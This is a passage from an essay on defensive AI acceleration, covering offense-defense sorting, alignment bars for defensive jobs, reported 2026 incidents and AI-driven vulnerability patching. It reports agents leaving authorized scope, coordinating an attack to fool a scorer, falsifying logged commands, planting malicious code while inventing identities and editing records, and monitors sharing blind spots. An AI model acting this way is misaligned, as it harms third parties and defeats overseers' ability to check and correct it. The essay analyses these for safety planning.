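| Quantum-safe encryption | Yes | Some, since it hides their messages too | No | Yes | Only by hiding a weakness | Open, with outside review |
| Vaccine design | Yes | Little | Sometimes, live pathogens for testing | Yes | Only by withholding it | Open designs, secure laboratories |
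| Self-spreading animal vaccine | No | Some, the method of spreading | Yes, an engineered virus | Unclear | Hard to aim at anyone | Look for a substitute |
| DNA-order screening | Mostly, though it blocks orders | Yes, from the list of dangerous sequences | Yes, that list | The software does, the list may not | Yes, by watching or refusing customers | Shared software, guarded list |
| Vulnerability discovery | Yes, on one's own systems | A great deal | Yes, working exploits | Only after repairs | Yes, by keeping flaws for its own use | Findings go first to those who can repair |
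| Pathogen prediction | Yes | A great deal | Sometimes, enhanced pathogens | Only if vaccines come first | Rarely | Few holders, no enhancement in the laboratory |
| Network monitoring | Yes, on one's own network | Some, by learning what it misses | Yes, records of private traffic | Mostly | Yes | Local control, short storage |
| AI-agent detection | Yes, until it blocks someone | Some, by practicing evasion | Sometimes, agents trained to evade it | Less well | Yes, by shutting people out | Guarded methods, right of appeal |
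| Missile defense of cities | No, it destroys missiles in flight | Yes, a shield against retaliation | No | Disputed | Rarely | Agreement with rivals |

Air filtration is the only task in the table with no bad answers. Quantum-safe encryption comes close, although Sandberg lists encryption among the technologies whose value people still dispute. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, citing crime and national security, and largely failed because code is easy to copy. But quantum-safe encryption gives criminals little that is new, because it mostly preserves the protection that they and everyone else already have.

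DNA-order screening may become harder to classify as purely defensive as it improves. Sandberg wants it to do more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens, since a malicious customer could order something that isn't on the list. But recognizing unfamiliar threats would require a model of what makes a sequence dangerous, and an attacker would probably gain more from that model than from the list.

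### When a shield makes war more likely

Missile defense can increase the danger of war between countries with nuclear weapons, even though interceptors look defensive, since they do nothing until somebody fires a missile. Jervis explains that these countries deter each other through second-strike capability, meaning each can still destroy the other's cities after being attacked. A country that can shield its cities has less to fear from starting a war.

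Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and its rival builds a shield that can stop 50. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, but if the rival strikes first and destroys 950 missiles on the ground, the shield can stop all the rest. Because the shield is far more useful to a rival that attacks first, the country with 1,000 missiles may respond by building more or planning to fire sooner. These numbers are invented, and no real planner could count on destroying exactly 950 missiles, but they show why a weak shield can worry a much stronger opponent.

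Whether interceptors encourage or discourage an attack can also depend on where they are placed. Jervis reports that some arms controllers opposed them around cities but favored them around missile fields, where they protect a country's ability to retaliate and so make a first strike against it less attractive.

AI could make this problem more serious. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert views, lists weapons that sufficiently advanced AI might make possible, including defenses that undermine mutual deterrence. It cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. This is speculative, but if he is right, the years before such a shield is finished would be especially dangerous, because a rival that expected it would have a reason to attack first. A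 program that treated missile defense as no riskier than air filtration would overlook this danger.

Pathogen prediction is hard to classify for a different reason. Knowing which mutations are dangerous helps defenders only if they can make and distribute a vaccine before somebody else can make the virus. For research that enhances pathogens, Sandberg proposes speeding up universal vaccines, which would protect against the whole class of viruses under study. These vaccines would make predicting mutations much less dangerous and perhaps less necessary. So the answers in the table can change when another technology arrives.

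### Why the terms belong in the label

Vulnerability discovery can be defensive or offensive, depending on who runs it and what happens to the results. A defensive program should include a team that uses AI to find flaws in a hospital's software, reports them only to the vendor, and publishes them after they are fixed. It should exclude a team that runs the same AI on the same software but sells its findings to the highest bidder.

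A director can label a task by describing it in full, including what the AI produces, who may hold the output, when others get it and who can stop the work. "Vulnerability discovery" gives too little detail to approve or reject, but "searching hospital software for flaws, with findings sent only to vendors until they have a fix" is specific enough for someone to check whether the team is doing it.

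Limits built into the tool can also help. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the back, so that they couldn't be used to attack. Jervis remarks that most weapons can't be limited this way. Software allows more limits of this kind. For example, a scanner can be built to run only on systems whose owners have given permission. Anyone who can copy the scanner may be able to remove that limit, so it works much better for a tool that runs on the developer's own computers than for one that users can download.

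The number of groups that hold a dangerous result is one of the most important factors, because a result that is reasonably safe with five careful teams may not be safe with fifty equally careful ones. Sandberg describes this problem as the unilateralist's curse, which applies when a single actor is enough to bring something about for everyone. Suppose several well-meaning laboratories hold a dangerous result, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one publishes is about 10 percent with five laboratories and about 64 percent with fifty. This assumes that they decide independently, and consulting each other would reduce the risk.

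The director should return to the five questions whenever the terms change. That could happen because of a theft, a new owner, a decision to sell access, or a new AI model that turns published repairs into exploits faster than people install them. In that last case, the team's publications would help attackers more than they did the year before, even if its work had not changed.

### If nearly everything is dual-use

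The obvious objection to separating defensive tasks from dual-use ones is that it's hopeless, because nearly everything can help an attacker somehow. Diplomats heard the same objection in the disarmament talks between the world wars. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at, and the French foreign minister held that one could only ask about a country's intentions. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter Germany to help them.

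Experts also make large mistakes about what a technology can be used for. Sandberg recounts how Soviet censors in the 1960s let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no significant military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design the stealth bomber. If Cold War military censors could miss that use, a director sorting dozens of AI projects will miss things too.

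The British foreign secretary, John Simon, answered his colleagues that some cases were clearly on one side or the other even if no exact line could be drawn. Jervis agreed, and thought that asking which a weapon helps more, attack or defense, was often more useful than trying to classify it absolutely. In *d/acc*, Buterin similarly asks for tools that are "naturally more effective" for building and protecting than for destroying. An air filter could protect the staff of an illegal weapons laboratory, but they can already buy masks, while millions of people in offices and schools have no protection. By contrast, a working exploit for hospital software helps a gang far more than it helps any defender who already has the fix.

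This reply seems right to me for tasks near either end of the range, which is enough for a program to begin work. It is weaker in the middle, where the differences are small and people disagree about their size. Sandberg thinks a technology's effects are easier to foresee when the danger comes from its defining features, when it improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly. An AI tool that spreads worldwide within weeks lacks the last of these advantages. Releasing such tools in stages would make sense, since a company can widen access later but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

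Sorting tasks also doesn't show how much good each one does. The forum post *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* criticizes "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety is mainly a matter of speeding up defensive technologies until defense has the advantage. A harmless product could pass all five questions without helping to prevent a pandemic. Sandberg advises preferring technologies that act directly on the problem, can spread to wherever people need them, and have effects that people can measure without much dispute. Clean indoor air does well by those standards. Many AI projects with "defense" in their names would still have to show which attack they stop and how anyone could verify it.

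## Deciding how much alignment each defensive job needs

The five sorting questions cover what a project produces and who ends up holding it, but the director also has to decide how far to trust the AI system that does the work. The case for defensive acceleration assumes that protective work requires less alignment than work capable of attack. This is true of some jobs called defense, but others require about as much trust as anything an AI could do.

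### Reasons to expect a lower bar

Many defensive jobs have an end. For example, an engineer can give an AI a copy of one program, a description of one flaw, and a few hours without internet access, then shut it down when it delivers the fix. A misaligned AI has few chances to do anything else in that time. By contrast, the job of keeping the country's networks safe never ends, and almost any action could serve it.

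Many of the products can also be inspected. The easiest to check is a machine-checked proof, a mathematical argument that a program does exactly what its specification requires, written in enough detail that a small, simple program can verify every step. A valid proof is equally good whether it comes from a hostile or an honest system. Patches are harder to check, because tests and human reviewers catch many faults but not all.

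Failure also does fairly little harm. If the system gives up or writes a useless repair, the hospital still has the same flaw and has lost only some time, whereas a mistake by a system that can disable other people's servers can take those servers down.

This can work even if the system lacks good intentions, as long as people see enough of its work and restrict its access enough that its intentions matter less.

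### Reasons to doubt it

Finding a flaw takes much the same skill as exploiting it, so giving a system a defensive job doesn't make it less able to attack.

Defenders also need deep access. An intruder may spend weeks trying to gain the power to change a hospital's systems, but the hospital gives its defender that power on the first day, so a misaligned defender would already have the access an intruder wants.

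The objection about sabotage is the most serious one, because a sabotaged defense can seem to work until somebody attacks it. If an AI plants a hidden hole in a patch, the hospital can run normally for years without anyone noticing. So a failed defense leaves things as they were only when the AI made an honest attempt. After sabotage, the hospital can be worse off than before, because it may have dropped other precautions once it believed it was safe.

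These objections don't apply equally to every job. An AI that writes patches can work on a copy of the software while someone else installs the result, which removes most of its access. Sabotage is a small worry for proofs. The main remaining danger is that the specification describes the wrong property, so the AI that writes the proof shouldn't also write the specification. All three objections apply in full to a system that must act on live networks within seconds.

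### The same system in three jobs

Expected loss is a rough way to weigh these arguments together. It is the chance that the system misbehaves, times the chance that the checks miss it, times the damage that follows. The units below are invented, but one unit could stand for one hospital losing its computers for a day. The same system does all three jobs and has a 5 percent chance of misbehaving in each.

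| Job | Chance of misbehavior | Chance that checks miss it | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing machine-checked proofs | 0.05 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Writing patches that people review | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Responding to attacks by disabling other people's machines | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 250 |

The responder's expected loss is 1,000 times the patch writer's, although both use the same system. A factor of 10 comes from weaker checks, since the responder acts before anyone can review its decision. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the responder's access to machines that belong to many organizations.

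The formula also gives the alignment bar for each job. Suppose the director will accept an expected loss of one unit. The highest tolerable chance of misbehavior is then

1 / (chance that checks miss it × damage)

The highest acceptable probability that the system misbehaves is 20 percent for reviewed patches and 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000, for the responder. For proofs the limit comes out above 100 percent, so even a system certain to misbehave would pass.

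Testing can't easily show that a system meets the responder's bar. A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 5,000 therefore takes about 15,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to be indistinguishable from the real job, because otherwise a system that behaves well only under observation would pass all of them.

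How much alignment a job needs depends mainly on how well people can check the AI system's work before relying on it, and on how much harm the system can do if they miss something. Defensive jobs often produce work that is easy to check and limit the harm the system can do, but a job doesn't need less alignment just because it is defensive.

The table assumes a fixed 5 percent miss rate for reviewers, which is too generous. Reviewers might miss 5 percent of honest mistakes, but a system that hides a flaw on purpose will choose a kind they tend to overlook. If they miss half of those, the patch writer's expected loss rises to 2.5.

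Repetition can raise the expected loss much further. Suppose the system writes 1,000 patches and, if it is misaligned, plants a flaw in every one. Reviewers who miss 5 percent of the flaws let about 50 through. If each does 100 units of damage and the chance of misalignment is 5 percent, the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 × 100 = 250, the same as the responder's. But if the team stops the system the first time it catches a planted flaw and rechecks all the earlier patches, the expected loss stays close to 0.25. The patch writer can therefore be held to a low alignment standard only if people recognize a planted flaw as sabotage rather than an ordinary bug, and then stop the system.

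### How often agents left their authorized scope in 2026

The 5 percent figure is invented, but several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how often capable agents leave their authorized scope. Most of the evidence comes from exercises in which testers told models to hack something and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The public doesn't get models without those filters, but a defensive program might need them.

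The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On July 8 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which each agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face.

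The agents attacked Hugging Face for a rather petty reason, mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken with the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scorer. The agents' instructions made the limits clear, and they recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

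Whether an agent misbehaved depended on its situation and on what the other agents were doing. Only a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched found the message board, but over 90 percent of the 533 active on it when the attack got under way quickly joined in. Each agent's chance of misbehaving was neither fixed nor independent of the others'. A director who runs many copies of one model should plan for common-cause failure, in which many copies fail together for the same reason.

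About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. OpenAI accepts that its models took actions misaligned with their assigned tasks. The investigation didn't cover how training produced this behavior, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Later in July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks for practice attacks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents left their scope and took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). GPT-5.6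 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent). The other five models took none in 44 runs.

These percentages are not very reliable. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, though other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks agents could attack, but nobody had told them how they could use the internet.

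Human error played a larger part in Anthropic's case. After OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its model Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Claude mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

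The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real in all four of its runs and kept attacking. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased test model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds the newest model's behavior somewhat encouraging but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend. It has since counted a fourth incident, and a scan of a much larger set of transcripts found no others as severe.

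Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That seems fair for most of the runs, though less so for Opus 4.7. The distinction is only partly reassuring for someone running a defensive program, because people will also write the scope descriptions for defensive agents and will get some of them wrong. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of misbehavior, because it doesn't account for how many of the other runs exposed the model to a real target.

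AISI then tested for the behavior in a simulation, where no real system was at risk. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that others will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one against targets outside its scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still did it occasionally. The main limit on this result is that a model may notice signs of a simulation, and might then attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or less freely because somebody is probably watching.

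OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. According to the security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results could be accurate, since they come from different situations. A director who read only one would put Astra's chance of misbehavior at either zero or 29 percent, so the model needs testing in the job it will actually do, with the access it will have.

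We can accept much of this uncertainty for the patch writer. Using 29.2 percent instead of 5 percent raises its expected loss from 0.25 to about 1.5 units, but raises the responder's from 250 to 1,460.

### How well the checks worked

AISI's worst run closely resembled a real trial of the reviewed-patch job. An agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project, and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, which is encouraging, but the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged the change. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. We also can't tell from one refusal how often reviewers would miss such a change.

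Detection was slower than review. AISI contained the incident within an hour of an alert on July 28, but the behavior had begun on July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the runs as they happened. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach about its incidents had noticed the intrusion. The malicious software that Mythos 5 published stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, through which Claude got into more of the company's infrastructure. This was an accident, but it illustrates the objection about deep access.

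A director can't rely on an agent's own records either. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained falsified actions, where the agent recorded one command but had run another. Every case they found was a small test, and the agents' stated reasoning concerned the automatic scorer rather than human overseers. A defensive program should still keep its logs where the agent can't write to them.

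AI checkers make mistakes, and a checker that runs on the same model as the worker may share its blind spots. The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had to turn off its cyberattack filters to let them do this. The copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary of a plainly malicious act didn't make clear that the act was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that the copies were deliberately lying but weren't confident they would have caught it. Anthropic's larger scan also risked shared blind spots, since it used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts of Claude's behavior.

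Asking for permission helps only if a person answers. In AISI's September test, Astra often asked before attacking and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The thousand-patch example depended on people stopping when they first caught something, which OpenAI failed to do in July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Before the summer, AISI had decided that the risk of giving agents open internet access was acceptable and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that decision as models improved.

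### The loss from leaving the defense unbuilt

Refusing to use a system also has a downside. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

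The network had automatic protection but no security staff or AI to respond to an attack, and it was much smaller than most real ones. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. Still, a hospital with old software and no security staff at night is at greater risk than it was a year earlier.

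A director can compare the two losses using the same invented units. Suppose attacks through unrepaired flaws do 20 units of damage to a group of hospitals in an average year, and reviewed patches would halve that. Suppose also that a fast-spreading attack, which would do 10,000 units of damage, has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, so the expected damage is 200 units a year. A responder that can disable anyone's machines would prevent half of that expected damage. One that can disconnect only the machines of organizations that have agreed to it would prevent 40 percent, and could do at most 500 units of damage itself. The patch writer still has a 5 percent chance of misbehaving, and reviewers still have a 5 percent chance of missing it if it does. For both responders, those chances are still 5 percent and 50 percent.

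| Option | Loss prevented | Expected loss from misbehavior | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed patches | 10 | 0.25 | 9.75 |
| Responder for consenting organizations | 80 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Responder for anyone's machines | 100 | 250 | −150 |

The comparison easily justifies using AI to write patches, even if the alternative is slower human programmers rather than nothing. The responder with power over everyone does more harm than good. Compared with building nothing, it would become worthwhile once its chance of misbehavior fell below 2 percent. But it should be compared with the limited responder, which provides most of the benefit. The extra authority prevents only 20 more units of loss and adds 4,750 units if the responder misbehaves, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of misbehavior is below about 0.4 percent, roughly a fifth of the first threshold.

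A higher risk of attack changes this ranking only slightly. If the fast-spreading attack became three times as likely, the responder with power over everyone would now beat doing nothing by 50 units, but the limited one would do so by about 227. The risk of attack is a good reason to build protection quickly, but a much weaker reason to give an AI wide powers when a narrower version would prevent most of the damage.

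Speed can weaken the checks, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh advised organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. That may be enough time to run automatic tests and have a person read a short patch, but a hurried team will be tempted to skip the reading. With no review, a misaligned system that wrote a thousand patches would leave a thousand planted flaws instead of fifty, and nobody would have caught the first one. It would be safer to start with repairs short enough to review properly, and to install them on a few machines before the rest.

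## Cyber defense: finding, fixing and replacing vulnerable software

Even a small repair may take weeks to reach the machines that need it. In October 2026 the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, changed four lines to close a flaw that could let a stranger take over a server without logging in. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the flaw went back to version 4.4, about ten years old. A researcher at Anthropic reported it, and the company's model Claude wrote a working attack to show that it was real. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins scanned the internet and found about 2.1 million servers that accept the type of connection the attack uses. On October 31, about two weeks after the repair, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still vulnerable, and Hutchins was already seeing traffic that looked like a search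 for targets.

Before a software flaw stops being dangerous, someone has to discover it, confirm it, tell the software's maintainers, write, test and release a patch, and install the patch on every affected machine. AI has made the early steps much faster, but the later steps, which still depend on people, determine how much safer anyone gets.

### Finding flaws and confirming them

Fuzzing, the older automatic way to find flaws, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it crash. It works poorly when a program only processes inputs that follow complicated rules.

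The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, gives the best controlled evidence of what AI adds to cyber defense. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source projects in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws the organizers had not planted and produced 11 patches for them.

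Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with ordinary fuzzing. The teams' systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, probably mostly because they used language models. But the ranking depended largely on reliability. The systems that came second and third both stopped working partway through the final, and Zhang and colleagues think a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

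DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is the cost of one success, such as proving that a flaw exists or patching it, rather than the full cost of fixing a flaw. This definition comes from DARPA's slides, which the runner-up, Trail of Bits, posted as *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. One flaw could produce several successes for each of seven teams. Together the teams spent $359,000 on computing, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. This is still cheap, and it includes a lot of duplicated work, but it leaves out the salaries of the people who spent two years building the systems. The finalists then turned to real software for a further round of prizes, and had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

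The clearest single success came from Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to look for unknown flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that in July 2025 Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database engine SQLite that only attackers knew about, in time for the flaw to be patched before they used it. Attackers were already interested in this flaw, whereas most flaws that defenders find might never have interested them. This is only one case, and the account comes from Google itself.

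By late 2026, AI agents could find software vulnerabilities in large numbers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an October run against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage. One group of agents picked out the 7 percent of the code that mattered most for security. A second found 2,308 possible flaws in that code within 12 hours. A third triggered 1,724 of them on isolated virtual machines, a sensible precaution because other OpenAI agents had left their authorized scope in July. The last group wrote working attacks for 948 distinct flaws, each of which gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per flaw. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić,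 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, produced 24 working attacks.

Agents can often confirm a flaw by making the attack work, but their reports still need checking. In an early run they reported 200 successes, and human reviewers found that 20 of those had exploited a different unknown flaw from the one being tested. OpenAI added an independent check for this, and its security researchers still review every attack, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's developers.

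### Glasswing and its backlog

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of what happens after software flaws are found. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 by giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not ready to release publicly because of its hacking ability. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members.

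Those partners mostly repair their own products. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, and those results look very different. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of these findings, and a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) records the dashboard's figures from May.

| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
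|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, about 21 new reports were sent and about three patches were released each day. At that rate, the existing backlog alone would take almost four years to clear.

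The real situation is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them, and many of the reports are recent. Some reports are also wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, compares only 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. That comparison seems unfair, because most of those findings haven't been reported to maintainers. The 217 also comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, a different count from the dashboard's 629. But the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. Even if slow bookkeeping explains part of the gap, discovery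 is far ahead of repair.

VulnCheck also counts about 1,650 findings that Anthropic has marked as duplicates, and treats them as a sign that flaws sat in the queue until somebody else reported them. The duplicates may be good news for defenders as a whole, because they are a rough measure of overlap between searchers, which favored the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Some, however, may be cases where Claude found the same flaw twice.

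The Linux run might provide another estimate of overlap. After ten days, according to Help Net Security, 61 of the flaws had patches, 43 more had patches in preparation, and people were publicly discussing 299. If others had found all of these independently, the overlap would be more than 40 percent. However, Hackaday describes them as additional flaws that other contributors were handling, and OpenAI was also submitting reports, so that figure isn't reliable yet.

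Anthropic holds nearly 33,000 possible flaws that it hasn't reported, and a thief who copied the list could use it to attack software that hasn't been patched. Vulnerability discovery is dual-use because it produces lists like this. A program that can't repair what it finds should consider searching less and repairing more, or at least guard the list as carefully as the model. For findings it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details, so that outsiders can later verify what it had found without learning about the flaw early.

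### Reporting, patching and testing

By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the maintainers 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. This works only if the maintainers have time to read the report. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Severe flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company now paces its reports to what maintainers can handle.

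Maintainers were already receiving floods of worthless AI-written reports, and a better model won't necessarily stop them. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to projects that sign up, without a person checking each one first. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that human validation had become the company's bottleneck. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, rejected 19 of the scanner's first 34 published reports. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to judge the other nine.

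This seems to contradict the dashboard, where outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. The results differ partly because the firms ask whether a bug is real, even if a maintainer will never bother to fix it, while the curl team asks whether it is a security problem. Still, skipping the human check saves Anthropic time by shifting work to the maintainers, most of whom don't work for Anthropic.

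AI can also draft the patch. In Anthropic's Claude Security, a tool for companies, the model writes a fix for each confirmed finding and a person approves or rejects it. Customers patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says this was much faster than the open-source work largely because companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer in another organization. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that repairs flaws in other people's projects. It had contributed 72 fixes in six months, and DeepMind researchers had reviewed each one.

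That review is necessary because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple AI agents the planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, along with inputs that triggered them. Two people then checked each patch that built correctly, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. They rejected 20 of 53 patches (38 percent) from one agent and 26 of 57 (46 percent) from the other. Some patches treated only the symptom. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Others closed one route to the flaw and left another open, or changed what the program did in ways that the tests didn't cover.

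The agents used a model from early 2025, and newer models should do better, but checking the results may remain much more expensive than running the model. The model fees came to about $341, while checking took two person-weeks. In the competition itself, the share of correct patches ranged from 23 to 100 percent across teams. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several different attacks, fuzz the repaired program, or have a model criticize the patch before submitting it. A program director can require all three at little expense and have people review only the patches that pass.

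A wrong patch can be worse than none, because people close the report and stop looking while the public record points to where the flaw still is.

### The gap between release and installation

Open-source developers usually publish a fix in the project's own code before distributors such as Ubuntu and Red Hat adapt it to the versions their customers run. In the meantime, anyone can read the fix and work out the flaw. The Linux fix in October replaced one memory-release function with another that waits for all readers to finish, which comes close to describing the attack. OpenAI expects this to get worse. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* quotes its prediction that even weaker models may be able to build attacks once a flaw is disclosed.

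Adapting repairs to old software is slow, skilled work that AI could speed up. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell program does this for Java libraries, and Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that it has found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws. A Red Hat manager called adapting the fixes "the real work". The companies named no libraries and gave no severity ratings, so outsiders can't check the claim. Customers get the fix for the version they run without having to wait for the public release, as everyone else must.

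Administrators can sometimes protect a system before a patch is available. Against the October flaw, they could turn off the connection feature the attack used, or install a firewall rule that dropped an unusual kind of packet found in almost no legitimate traffic. Such measures are quick to write and easy to reverse, and a program could have them ready when it reports the flaw.

Funding has started to address the bottleneck in fixing software, but only partly. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (TNW, 2026), with grants for patching, automating patching, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. The $35 million is in credits for using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Its earlier direct donations came to $4 million. Credits help maintainers who lack tools, but they don't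 pay for more of a maintainer's time. No published count shows how many machines have installed the patches, and the dashboard's figure for patched flaws comes with a warning that it doesn't measure this. Paying people to install updates in hospitals and small utilities might do more good than doubling the number of flaws found.

### How good the same models are at attack

AISI measures models' ability to attack by placing them in simulated company networks and recording how far they get on their own. Woodward and Rogoyski collect several results from 2026. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it, for about £65 an attempt. None had finished it, but by May, Claude Mythos Preview had finished both of AISI's simulated networks.

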